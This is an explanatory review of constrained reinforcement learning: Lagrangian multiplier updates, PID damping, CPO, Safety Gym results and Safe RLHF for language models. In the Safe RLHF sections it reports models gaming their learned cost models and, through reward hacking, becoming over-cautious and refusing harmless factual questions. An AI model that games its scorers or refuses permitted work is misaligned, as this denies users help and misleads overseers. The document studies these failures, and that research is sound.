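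Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks under the plain rule. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, adding a proportional term damped the swings at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200. A larger step-size also shortened the swings and eventually removed them. In the two-reply example, by contrast, the policy keeps pace with λ and only large steps cause trouble. But with a very large step-size, λ jumped between extremes from one round to the next, and the robot collected less reward. A third term, which raises λ whenever cost is rising, removed the remaining overshoot and slowed cost's rise towards the limit, which is useful if a person may need to step in. With all three terms, the rule is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which is common in industrial machinery.

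Researchers have since developed other ways to steady λ. The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a penalty on the square of the excess, and Ramirez and colleagues treat it as equivalent to proportional-integral control. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), the augmented version kept λ steadier than the standard one and reached the safety threshold sooner. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and includes the plain and PID rules as special cases. This controller has so far been tested only in simulation.

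### Guarantees for the last policy

Many guarantees for the plain method cover only the average over all rounds, but developers release the last policy. The run with a step-size of 25 would pass a test based on that average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proves that the final policy and the final λ approach the right ones if training uses *optimistic* updates. In each round, the algorithm predicts where the policy and λ are heading and uses that prediction to correct the actual step.

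For λ, their experiments replace the latest excess, e_t, with 2e_t − e_{t−1}. If the excess has just fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, the update uses 0.1. This is similar to the older damping, because the expression equals e_t plus the latest change in e. Summing that over the rounds gives the running total of excesses plus the current one, which is proportional-integral control with equal coefficients. The main difference is that Li and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of λ.

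The theorem assumes that some policy stays strictly under budget, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every reply at least some minimum probability. If training can set each reply's probability freely, the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor each round. For a neural network, the proof shows only that training gets close to the solution, and how close depends on how accurately it computes each update.

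Li and colleagues illustrate the result with a two-action problem that has a limit of 0.3 and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.05), which makes the policy react sharply to λ. By the calculation above, a fully responding policy would stop converging at a step-size of about 0.48. They used 0.6, and the ordinary updates oscillated without converging, while the optimistic ones converged.

They also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and deliberately chose step-sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met its safety limit with competitive reward, while the ordinary one ended up less safe. This is evidence that the optimistic version tolerates badly chosen step-sizes, but not that it would beat a well-tuned ordinary run. Learned models, not people, scored the replies.

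### A multiplier that never stops growing

Sometimes λ keeps rising instead of settling or oscillating. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this often means no policy can satisfy the constraint. Suppose some prompts leave the assistant no safe option, so that every possible policy violates the constraint on at least 15 per cent of prompts. With a limit of 10 per cent and a step-size of 5, λ rises by at least 0.25 every round, without end. As it rises, training gives up more and more reward for smaller and smaller reductions in harm. The developer needs to change the limit or give the assistant a safe way to respond, because adjusting the step-size will not help.

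A cap on λ stops the growth, but the policy may then settle above its budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cap in a system that keeps adjusting λ at deployment. The researchers tried a series of fixed multipliers on each kind of task, and set the cap at the largest one before the average return fell to 75 per cent or less of its level without a penalty. On the training tasks, λ peaked on average at 25 to 46 per cent of the cap, usually within the first three episodes, and then declined slowly.

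### Solving for the constraint at every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the 2017 algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, recalculates the penalty at each update instead of carrying a multiplier over from the previous round. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, treats those effects as linear, and picks the best nearby policy within the limit. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a step aimed only at lowering cost. Finally, it searches for a shorter step if the result is worse than the linear estimates.

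With accurate estimates, CPO would cut the assistant's risky replies in the two-reply example from 73 per cent to 10 per cent in short steps and hold them there, without the overshoot. Unlike a multiplier, CPO doesn't have to wait for past violations to build up a penalty. But its guarantee depends on how accurate its estimates are, and Stooke and colleagues note that the search takes time.

### The Safety Gym results

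Ray and colleagues compared these methods on the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, which combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. *Point* turns and drives on a flat surface, *Car* has two driven wheels, and *Doggo* has four legs and 12 joints. The layout changes with every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, in episodes of 1,000 steps with d set to 25. The researchers ran each experiment three times, with a different random seed each time.

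The table averages the results over all 18 environments, with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, set to 1.

| Method | Return at the end | Violation at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Return is total reward per episode. Violation is the excess over the limit, as a share of PPO's excess. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode and PPO averages 100, a violation of 0.026 would mean about 27 unsafe steps, and a violation of 0.593 would mean about 69. The small violations for the Lagrangian methods may be partly noise, because a run under the limit counts as zero and can't offset one slightly over it.

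The two Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the budget but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of its reward but removed only about 40 per cent of the excess. Ray and colleagues, who included CPO's inventor, had not expected this result. They attributed it to approximation errors and inferred that these tasks were harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. Their version of CPO also left out a learned failure predictor used in the 2017 original.

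Much of the loss behind the averages of 0.24 and 0.331 in Ray and colleagues' results comes from one robot, Doggo, which averaged 0.0 with PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 with TRPO-Lagrangian. Without Doggo, the overall averages rise to 0.36 and 0.47. Ordinary PPO taught Doggo to walk, but a penalty that takes effect before the robot can walk may teach it to stay put, because a robot that barely moves touches few hazards. That is a failure to learn, so the overall averages don't show how much performance must be given up for safety. Stooke and colleagues later got good returns from Doggo with a damped multiplier, though under looser limits.

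More return is also lost where hazards are denser, as one would expect if some of the loss is unavoidable under the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 51 per cent of PPO's return in the sparser environments and 15 per cent in the denser ones. Ray and colleagues tuned their settings by hand and warned against treating the results as the best each algorithm could do, so the best policy within the limit may achieve a higher return than any of these figures.

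The last column of the table counts every unsafe step in training, including those before λ had risen. The Lagrangian runs contained about a quarter as many as ordinary PPO. Even a run that averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode would include 250,000 over 10 million steps. Ray and colleagues think methods that learn only from fresh experience can't reduce the number very far, because they must keep encountering hazards to learn about them. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) adds that the current λ may produce an unsafe policy at any point in training, and concludes that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial.

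### Later tests

Researchers now mostly use Safety-Gymnasium, an expanded successor to Safety Gym. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether an adjustable multiplier finds the right value. They trained the Point robot on four tasks, with 25 fixed values of λ per task and ten seeds. They looked for the value that brought cost to 25 and compared it with the plain update rule.

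The best fixed value differed from task to task, with no pattern a developer could use to guess it. Values above it reduced the return. The plain rule matched the best fixed value on Circle and Goal and beat it on the two harder tasks, Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the robot learns. A fixed λ makes the robot cautious from the start, whereas an adjustable one begins near zero, so the robot first learns to earn reward and then to do so within the limit. If they are right, the better result depends on violations early in training, which would be acceptable only in a simulator.

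Return also rose almost linearly with the cost limit. This may explain why fixed penalty values were so hard to choose, since a small error in the penalty then makes a large difference to violations, as in the two-reply example without the KL penalty.

Spoor and colleagues ran a second experiment, with six seeds, to compare the plain rule with proportional-integral control. The table gives the best return each achieved within the limit, and the share of time steps each spent over the limit after first reaching it.

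| Task | Plain rule: return | Plain rule: time over limit | Damped rule: return | Damped rule: time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never reached the limit | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

Damping made λ steadier on every task but reduced violations on only two. The researchers tried only one damped setting, so better tuning might well have helped on Goal. *Saute RL* (2022) also reports no significant difference between a PID rule and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. These results are weaker than those of Stooke and colleagues, who found an improvement in every environment they tested.

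Under the plain rule, the policy first got down to the limit, then spent between a fifth and nearly half of the remaining training time above it. Spoor and colleagues therefore suggest saving policies throughout training and releasing the best one that meets the limit. They regard Lagrangian methods as ways of eventually approaching a trade-off, and don't consider them inherently safe. Their tasks all involve steering around obstacles, and they propose repeating the work on newer benchmarks such as HASARD, in which robots rely on vision, and SafeOR-Gym, which covers industrial planning problems.

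CPO has sometimes done better than it did in Safety Gym. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) also used a limit of 25 and three seeds. On the Circle task, CPO finished with a return of 35.5 and a cost of 13, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 19.8 and a cost of 75. On the Goal task, CPO had the higher cost, at 43 compared with 27 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and neither earned a positive return. With so few runs and such different results, it is hard to say which method is better in general.

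### Violations in a row

A budget on total violations treats 25 unsafe steps in a row the same as 25 scattered through an episode. Eckel and colleagues think this hides the worst behaviour. They describe two paths that spend a similar total number of steps in a forbidden zone, but one stays inside for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They argue that long stays do more harm, and that the robot learns less from them than from brief crossings, which show it where the boundary is.

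They propose a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. To calculate it, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divide it by the episode's length, take the highest value in each batch and average over batches. For their main results, they split training into thirds and keep only the worst tenth of batches in each.

On the hardest of the paper's own tasks, CPO had the same cost rate as WCSAC, which limits average cost in the worse half of outcomes. With each method, 11 per cent of all training steps were unsafe. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, meaning that in WCSAC's worst batches the robot acted unsafely for half an episode without a break. The real difference is probably larger, because CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and the worst of ten episodes is usually worse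 than a single episode. This difference in batch size also makes some of the paper's other comparisons doubtful, such as the finding that TRPO-Lagrangian explores more dangerously than methods with one-episode batches.

A low EMCC doesn't mean a policy is safe. On three of the four tasks that Eckel and colleagues designed, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cut through the forbidden zone. It spent about nine of its 50 steps there, against a limit of five, and still had the lowest EMCC late in training, about 0.2. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC alongside total cost.

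How much this matters depends on the harm. A motor may burn out if it overheats for eight seconds in a row but not if it overheats for eight separate seconds, whereas breaking eight vases does the same damage in any order. One alternative, used in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to apply the constraint to each state separately, with a neural network supplying the multipliers.

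### Aiming for zero cost

Setting d to zero breaks the multiplier update. Cost in these tasks is never negative, so the excess is never negative either, and λ can't come down. In the two-reply example with a step-size of 5, λ would be about 7.2 after 100 rounds and 9.5 after 1,000, and still rising, because the KL penalty always leaves the risky reply some probability. The theorem of Li and colleagues doesn't apply here, since no policy can stay strictly under a budget of zero.

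*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that in Safety Gym, with a violation threshold of 0 instead of the usual 25, training became unstable and the Lagrangian methods couldn't earn a reasonable reward. The paper's own method, which plans the robot's path explicitly, earned much more reward with very few violations, though it didn't eliminate them.

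*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) reports a Safety Gym experiment in which its method took no unsafe actions, while CPO and both Lagrangian methods took some as they learned. The experiment simplified the problem by dividing the arena into a 50-by-50 grid. *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses a more general method. The robot learns a model of its surroundings that predicts both reward and cost, and plans with that model, so it can reject a dangerous plan without trying it. The robot still has to learn from experience what is dangerous.

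*Saute RL* gives the policy a running count of the budget it has left and aims to keep practically every episode within the limit. In a task where the Car robot drives to a series of goals, *Saute RL* reports an average cost of 0.22 during training, compared with 13.7 for a PID multiplier and 16.8 for CPO. The robot did its task about equally well with all three methods. At least 99 per cent of the *Saute RL* episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged at least 22 to bring the overall average to 0.22.

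## Safe RLHF: a budget applied to a language model

To apply a safety budget to a language model, a developer first needs a way to measure harm, because no simple program can count harmful replies the way a simulator can count how often a robot hits a vase. In 2023 Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on human judgements to do this. They called the method Safe RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

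The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions. It suited the experiment because it gave both harmful and harmless replies, sometimes to the same prompt. They trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected replies from the latest model, had people judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, they also red-teamed the latest model, which means they tried to provoke it into harmful replies, and added the prompts that worked to the training set.

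### Separate judgements of help and harm

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help becoming a serial killer. One reply refuses and the other starts to explain how. The explanation follows the instruction better but is far more harmful. Someone who has to pick the better reply must weigh following the instruction against avoiding harm, and two people may weigh these differently even if they agree on everything else about the replies.

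Dai and colleagues therefore asked separate questions. A worker first checked each reply, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and injustice
- violence and incitement
- financial and property crime
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying
- sexually explicit content
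- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The worker then compared pairs of replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each prompt had three to six replies, and so three to 15 pairs. The three rounds produced about 95,000 pairs in all.

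Workers still found it hard to keep the two qualities apart, so the researchers wrote a guide to the harm categories and another to the comparisons. They hired 70 of about 200 candidates. Each of the 70 had matched at least 90 per cent of the researchers' own answers in a test. The researchers checked at least a tenth of every batch and required 90 per cent agreement before accepting it. The labels therefore reflect the researchers' idea of harm, as applied by trained workers, rather than public opinion.

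Workers agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave one overall preference. If these figures describe choices between two replies, random guessing would have produced 50 per cent agreement. The researchers' approval rate for sampled work also fell below 80 per cent when workers gave overall preferences. Asking separate questions helped, but the gain was modest.

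### A cost score with a fixed zero

A reward model learns only from comparisons between replies to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every reply to one prompt changes none of those comparisons, so the scores for each prompt can have a different, arbitrary zero point. This does no harm when training maximises reward, because the policy chooses replies and not prompts. But to enforce a budget, training has to average costs over many prompts and compare the result with d, and that average means little if the zero point varies between prompts.

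Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to fix the zero. Take a pair of replies in which workers judged the first more harmful, and call their scores C₁ and C₂. Let s be +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for a reply labelled safe. Training the cost model makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$-\ln \sigma(C_1 - C_2)\; -\; \ln \sigma(s_1 C_1)\; -\; \ln \sigma(s_2 C_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

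The function σ turns any number into a probability. The first term is small when the more harmful reply has the higher score. The other two are small when harmful replies score above zero and safe replies score below zero.

Suppose the first reply is harmful and scores 2, while the second is safe and scores −1. The ranking term is 0.05, and the label terms are 0.13 for the harmful reply and 0.31 for the safe one, which gives a total loss of 0.49. If the network scores both replies 5 points higher, the ranking term is still 0.05, but the safe reply now scores 4 and its label term rises to 4.02, so only the label terms discourage this shift.

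A score of 0 corresponds to a hypothetical reply exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful. For any other reply with score C, σ(C) is the modelled probability that a person would judge it more harmful than the boundary reply.

Both parts of the loss mattered. A cost model trained on first-round rankings alone predicted 69.5 per cent of comparisons and only 55.4 per cent of safety labels, little better than chance. A model trained on both rankings and labels reached 74.47 and 95.62 per cent, so the labels improved the ranking too. When the researchers instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, reinforcement learning reduced harm much less. A classifier is trained to separate safe from harmful replies, but not to give a terrible reply a higher cost than a slightly bad one, which may be why it guided the policy less well.

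### What a threshold of −3 means

Having settled for a limit on the average cost and not on every reply, Dai and colleagues still had to choose d. In the notation used here, d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. (Their own formula gives d the opposite sign.)

A reply's cost score is the logarithm of the odds that it would be judged more harmful than the boundary reply. A score of 0 means an even chance, −1 means 27 per cent, and −3 means 4.7 per cent. These probabilities apply only to single replies. Many very low scores can offset some high ones, so an average of −3 doesn't mean that 4.7 per cent of replies are harmful.

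Ramirez and colleagues praised thresholds for using the same units as the thing they limit, which lets a developer carry a limit from one model to the next. That advantage is weaker here because the units come from a learned network. Each round had a new cost model trained on different replies. From the second round onwards, the researchers also penalised large scores during the cost model's training, which pulls all scores towards zero. The −3 of the second round and the −3 of the third are therefore on different scales, and nobody can work out from the thresholds alone how much stricter −3 was than 0. The Safe RLHF paper introduces d as a way to control the probability of harmful replies, but that control is indirect. Lowering d should make harmful replies rarer, but developers can only find out by how much by measuring.

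### How the multiplier changes

The plain rule used for robots adds a multiple of the excess cost to λ. Safe RLHF changes the logarithm of λ instead:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, (\hat{C} - d)$$

Here α is the step size and Ĉ is a moving average of recent costs. This rule keeps λ above zero without a floor. The extra λ on the right appears because the update follows the slope of the penalty with respect to ln λ.

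With the first-round step-size of 0.01 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.02, from 5 to 5.53, or from 0.1 to 0.1002. If the excess stays the same, λ needs about 40 updates to climb from 1 to 5 but about 450 to climb from 0.1 to 1. The plain rule with the same step-size would need 200 and 45 updates. The logarithmic rule thus raises λ quickly when it is already large and slowly when it is small. A model that has been under budget for a long time, with λ close to zero, could become harmful again well before the penalty recovered. That may not have mattered much in the first round, which lasted roughly 300 steps, and Dai and colleagues raised the step-size to 0.04 for the other two rounds.

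They also handled the KL penalty unusually. They subtracted it from the reward, added it to the cost, and then divided the combined objective by 1 + λ. Multiplying that division back out gives the objective in points of reward:

$$r - \lambda c - \beta(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}$$

As λ rises, so does the penalty for moving away from the reference model. β is 0.1 in all three rounds, so a λ of 4 makes the KL weight 0.5. This matters when comparing Safe RLHF with fixed penalties.

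### What happened to the model

Workers labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's replies to the researchers' evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. Human judges and OpenAI's GPT-4 also compared the models' replies in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the outcomes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The table gives Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B and the win rates they imply on the standard Elo scale.

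| Quality | Gain with human judges | Implied win rate | Gain with GPT-4 | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 363.86 | 89% | 244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | 237.98 | 80% | 268.31 | 82% |

Beaver-v3 was both more helpful and more harmless than Alpaca-7B, which was possible because Alpaca-7B was weak at both. In the third round, training mostly held harmlessness steady and improved helpfulness. The researchers attribute this to the adjustable multiplier, and one would expect the same from a budget once the policy is within it.

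The drop to 2.45 per cent is large, but it was measured on a small model from 2023 with a particular set of prompts. Many of those prompts targeted the 14 harm categories, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. The set also included a tenth of the red-team prompts, which the researchers had written against Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, and they don't report red-teaming Beaver-v3. Training covered only single exchanges, and the paper recommends further checks before and after the model replies.

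The fall from 53 to 2 per cent can't all be attributed to the budget, because each round also brought new judgements, new red-team prompts and a new starting point. To test the value of separate labels, Dai and colleagues had workers give overall preferences for the first-round replies and trained a model on those with ordinary RLHF. The model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. This comparison covers only one round and changes both the labels and the training objective. Without a three-round run on the same data with no budget, it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the budget.

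### Seven fixed weights

To test the multiplier more directly, Dai and colleagues trained models to maximise the reward minus ν times the cost, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with Alpaca-7B's. The two smallest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three largest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but still did worse than Safe RLHF. The researchers conclude that adjusting the balance during training works better than fixing it in advance.

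In theory, the right fixed weight should do equally well, as it does in the two-reply example with a KL penalty. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian form are equivalent if some policy is strictly within every limit and the range allowed for the multipliers includes the right values. If those conditions hold, something other than the budget itself must explain the gap.

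The coarse set of weights tested could be part of the explanation. In the two-reply example, with the KL weight at 0.1 instead of 1, raising the penalty weight by 1 divides the odds of the risky reply by about 22,000. The best policy could therefore go from almost always risky to almost always safe between one tested weight and the next. Real training stops long before it reaches the optimum, and its results change less sharply with the weight, but the ideal weight could still have been an untested value such as 1.4 or 3.

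The grid probably isn't the whole explanation. Changing a fixed weight mostly trades helpfulness against harmlessness. If the models trained with weights of 1 and 2 both trailed Safe RLHF on both measures, a model trained with a weight in between would have to beat them both on both measures to match Safe RLHF.

Safe RLHF also required choosing a threshold, a starting λ and a step-size. All three changed between rounds, and Dai and colleagues don't report how many combinations they tried. A well-chosen threshold can make a budget look better than it is, just as a well-chosen weight can for a penalty. They did pick the best stage of training for every method by the same procedure, so Safe RLHF didn't gain an advantage from that choice.

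The order of learning may matter more. With an adjustable λ, some updates concentrate on harm and later ones on helpfulness, whereas a fixed weight imposes the same compromise throughout. The order should make no difference to a fully trained policy, but the researchers stopped training early to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the two scoring models. Spoor and colleagues also credited the order of learning when an adjustable multiplier beat fixed ones on the harder robot tasks.

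The poor results at high fixed weights may also partly reflect a weaker KL penalty. The formula for the fixed-weight runs does not divide by 1 + ν. If those runs used the same β as Safe RLHF, a model trained with a weight of 10 had a KL penalty only one-eleventh as strong, measured in points of reward, as Safe RLHF would apply at λ = 10. That model could drift much further from the reference model and exploit the cost model more.

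Finally, the theory is about average scores from the reward and cost models, while the comparison used GPT-4's preferences. A policy can score well on both models and still give replies that a separate judge rates poorly. The paper also gives no results from repeated runs, so some of the difference between neighbouring points may be due to chance.

The experiment is good evidence that Safe RLHF was easier to get right than a fixed weight picked from a short list, which fits what Ramirez and colleagues found on their small classification task. It doesn't establish that a budget can reach policies that no fixed weight can. A better test would be to take the λ at which a Safe RLHF run settles, use it as a fixed weight with the same KL scaling, and repeat both runs several times. Some researchers have since returned to fixed penalties. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the goal of limiting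 expected cost but proposes reaching it with a fixed penalty.

### Does the cost model just move the problem?

Critics say constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Handwritten specifications fail by leaving out some kinds of unsafe behaviour or by accidentally rewarding harmful behaviour.

In 2019 Ray and colleagues replied that developers can learn costs from people, and that learned prohibitions should carry over to new tasks. They also conjectured that separating what a system should do from what it must not do narrows the learning problem, which should reduce the data needed.

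Safe RLHF provides some evidence on this. The table shows how often its scoring models agreed with workers on test data. The last column is for models trained on data from all three rounds.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, comparisons | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, comparisons | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

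The cost model clearly learned something, because guessing would get half the comparisons right. It may be close to the highest accuracy these labels allow. If each worker gives the majority's answer with probability q, independently of the others, two workers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The reported 66.53 per cent agreement on safety implies that q is about 0.79, so a model that always predicted the majority's answer would match only 79 per cent of individual choices. This rough calculation suggests that most of the remaining error comes from disagreement among workers, and that a larger network would add little.

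The cost model's accuracy on the safety labels is harder to interpret. It fell by about 10 points once red-team prompts entered the data. Safe replies also made up a growing share of the data, because the model being trained was getting safer. The paper's counts of labelled pairs imply that 49 per cent of the paired replies were safe in the first round, 70 per cent in the second and 89 per cent in the third. If the third-round test replies had the same mix, calling every reply safe would have been right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the cost model. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the harmful replies a cost model catches.

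The cost model's errors matter more as a policy improves. Suppose 245 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the rate for Beaver-v3, and the cost model is right 86 per cent of the time for both harmful and harmless replies. It would give positive scores to about 210 harmful replies and nearly 1,400 harmless ones. Pushing the average cost down further would penalise many harmless replies, and refusing more often may be the policy's safest way to avoid those penalties.

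The evidence for transfer is weaker still. Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in every round, even though the task and the harm categories stayed the same. The model trained on all three rounds ranked replies less accurately than any of the single-round models did on their own data. This suggests that a cost model needs fresh judgements as the policy and its users' prompts change, although the pooled test data may have been harder. The result doesn't refute the conjecture of Ray and colleagues, which concerned different tasks. Collecting and checking the judgements took about three weeks per round, while training took 10 to 20 hours.

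Learning a cost also leaves open what people should count as harm. During red-teaming, researchers asked Beaver-v2 to explain the advantages of restricting access to education. It offered some, such as less crowded classes, and they recorded this as a successful attack. Beaver-v3 refused the same request. A debating coach or a historian might well prefer Beaver-v2's reply. One of the 14 harm categories is controversial topics and politics, which another team could reasonably have left out or defined more narrowly.

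The 2019 reply is therefore about half right. People can teach a network to apply a standard of harm with useful accuracy, which nobody has managed with a handwritten formula for harmful language. But the researchers still chose the standard when they wrote the guides and decided which batches to reject. Learning the cost also added a risk, because a policy can exploit the learned cost's errors. Dai and colleagues dealt with this partly by having people read replies from different stages of training and choosing a stage before the exploitation began. They rightly did not trust the result just because it met the budget.

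### Newer models and successors

The most informative later test of Safe RLHF appears in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method. They ran Safe RLHF on three newer models, using data derived from the original project, and compared it with Reward Soup, which trains one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness and then averages their parameters with equal weight. Their own method also combines separately trained models, but without reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, with higher scores better on both.

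| Starting model | Quality | Safe RLHF | Reward Soup | Preference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 5.36 | 5.55 | 5.64 |
| | Harmlessness | 7.48 | 8.65 | 7.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness | 5.94 | 5.81 | 6.09 |
| | Harmlessness | 8.44 | 8.60 | 8.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpfulness | 3.40 | 4.90 | 4.97 |
| | Harmlessness | 8.47 | 8.70 | 7.36 |

Safe RLHF made all three models fairly harmless, but its helpfulness on Mistral-7B was very poor. Reward Soup, with a fixed half-and-half mixture, beat it on both helpfulness and harmlessness for two of the three models. That counts against any general claim that adjusting the balance during training is better than fixing it. But the ranking depends on the judge. When Liang and colleagues used the original project's scoring models, Safe RLHF beat Reward Soup on both qualities for Llama-3.2-3B.

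They also put 817 harmless factual questions to the models trained from Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o rate each reply from 0 for no refusal to 1 for complete refusal. Safe RLHF averaged 0.212, Reward Soup 0.189 and preference vectors 0.101. In a small study, student volunteers ranked replies from four systems. Safe RLHF won 55 per cent of its pairwise comparisons on harmlessness but only 32 per cent on helpfulness.

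Liang and colleagues blame reward hacking, meaning that the policy earned good harmlessness scores by being excessively cautious. A budget is supposed to prevent that, since λ should fall once the policy is within its limit. Yet the two Llama models had average costs of about −5.0 and −5.4 by the original project's cost model, far below the thresholds of 0 and −3 that Dai and colleagues used. Perhaps the new runs had a stricter threshold, which the paper doesn't report, or λ fell too slowly. The cost model used for scoring may also have had a different scale from the one used in training. The paper gives a KL weight of 0.02 for reinforcement learning, a fifth of the original value. If Safe RLHF used that too, its policies had more freedom to exploit their cost models.

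Most of these results come from single runs by researchers who were mainly interested in another method and may have tuned Safe RLHF less carefully than their own. The results show that applying the 2023 recipe to new models can make them over-cautious. It is still unclear whether a properly tuned budget would do the same.

Other teams have extended the method or reused its data. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that take images as well as text, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than the alternatives across five benchmarks, including a clear improvement on ordinary RLHF. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70m, a model about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B, on 10,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data to test whether their algorithm converged. Its objective did decrease during training, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether larger assistants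 become safer.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF that change its constraint. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than just the average. Another successor, SafeDPO, keeps the aim of Safe RLHF but uses supervised learning to reach it. LARA, the 2026 paper's own method, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes its reply.

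## Meeting a budget without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF keeps several large networks in memory and changes the policy and λ together throughout training. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) say that Beaver-v3 needed eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, whereas they ran most of their own experiments on one. Since 2024 researchers have looked for ways to meet the same kind of limit with less computing power. Most of their methods rely on the fact that, with a KL penalty, the best policy for any given λ has a simple formula.

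### The best policy for a given λ

For a reward r, a cost c, a KL weight β and a fixed λ, the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big((r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's net score, r − λc. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

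For a given prompt, the average net score of any policy π minus its KL penalty equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_λ). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π_λ are identical, so π_λ is the best policy. The equation for the odds of a risky reply in the two-reply example is the special case where β is 1 and the reference model gives each reply half the time.

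Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it sums over every reply the model could write. But finding the right λ requires only the average cost of π_λ, which we can estimate from a sample of the reference model's replies. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model has written three replies to a prompt, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and costs of 2, 0 and −1. If we weight each reply by the exponential of its net score, the weighted average cost is 1.24 when λ is 0 and −0.11 when λ is 1. Trying another λ changes the weights but requires no new replies or training.

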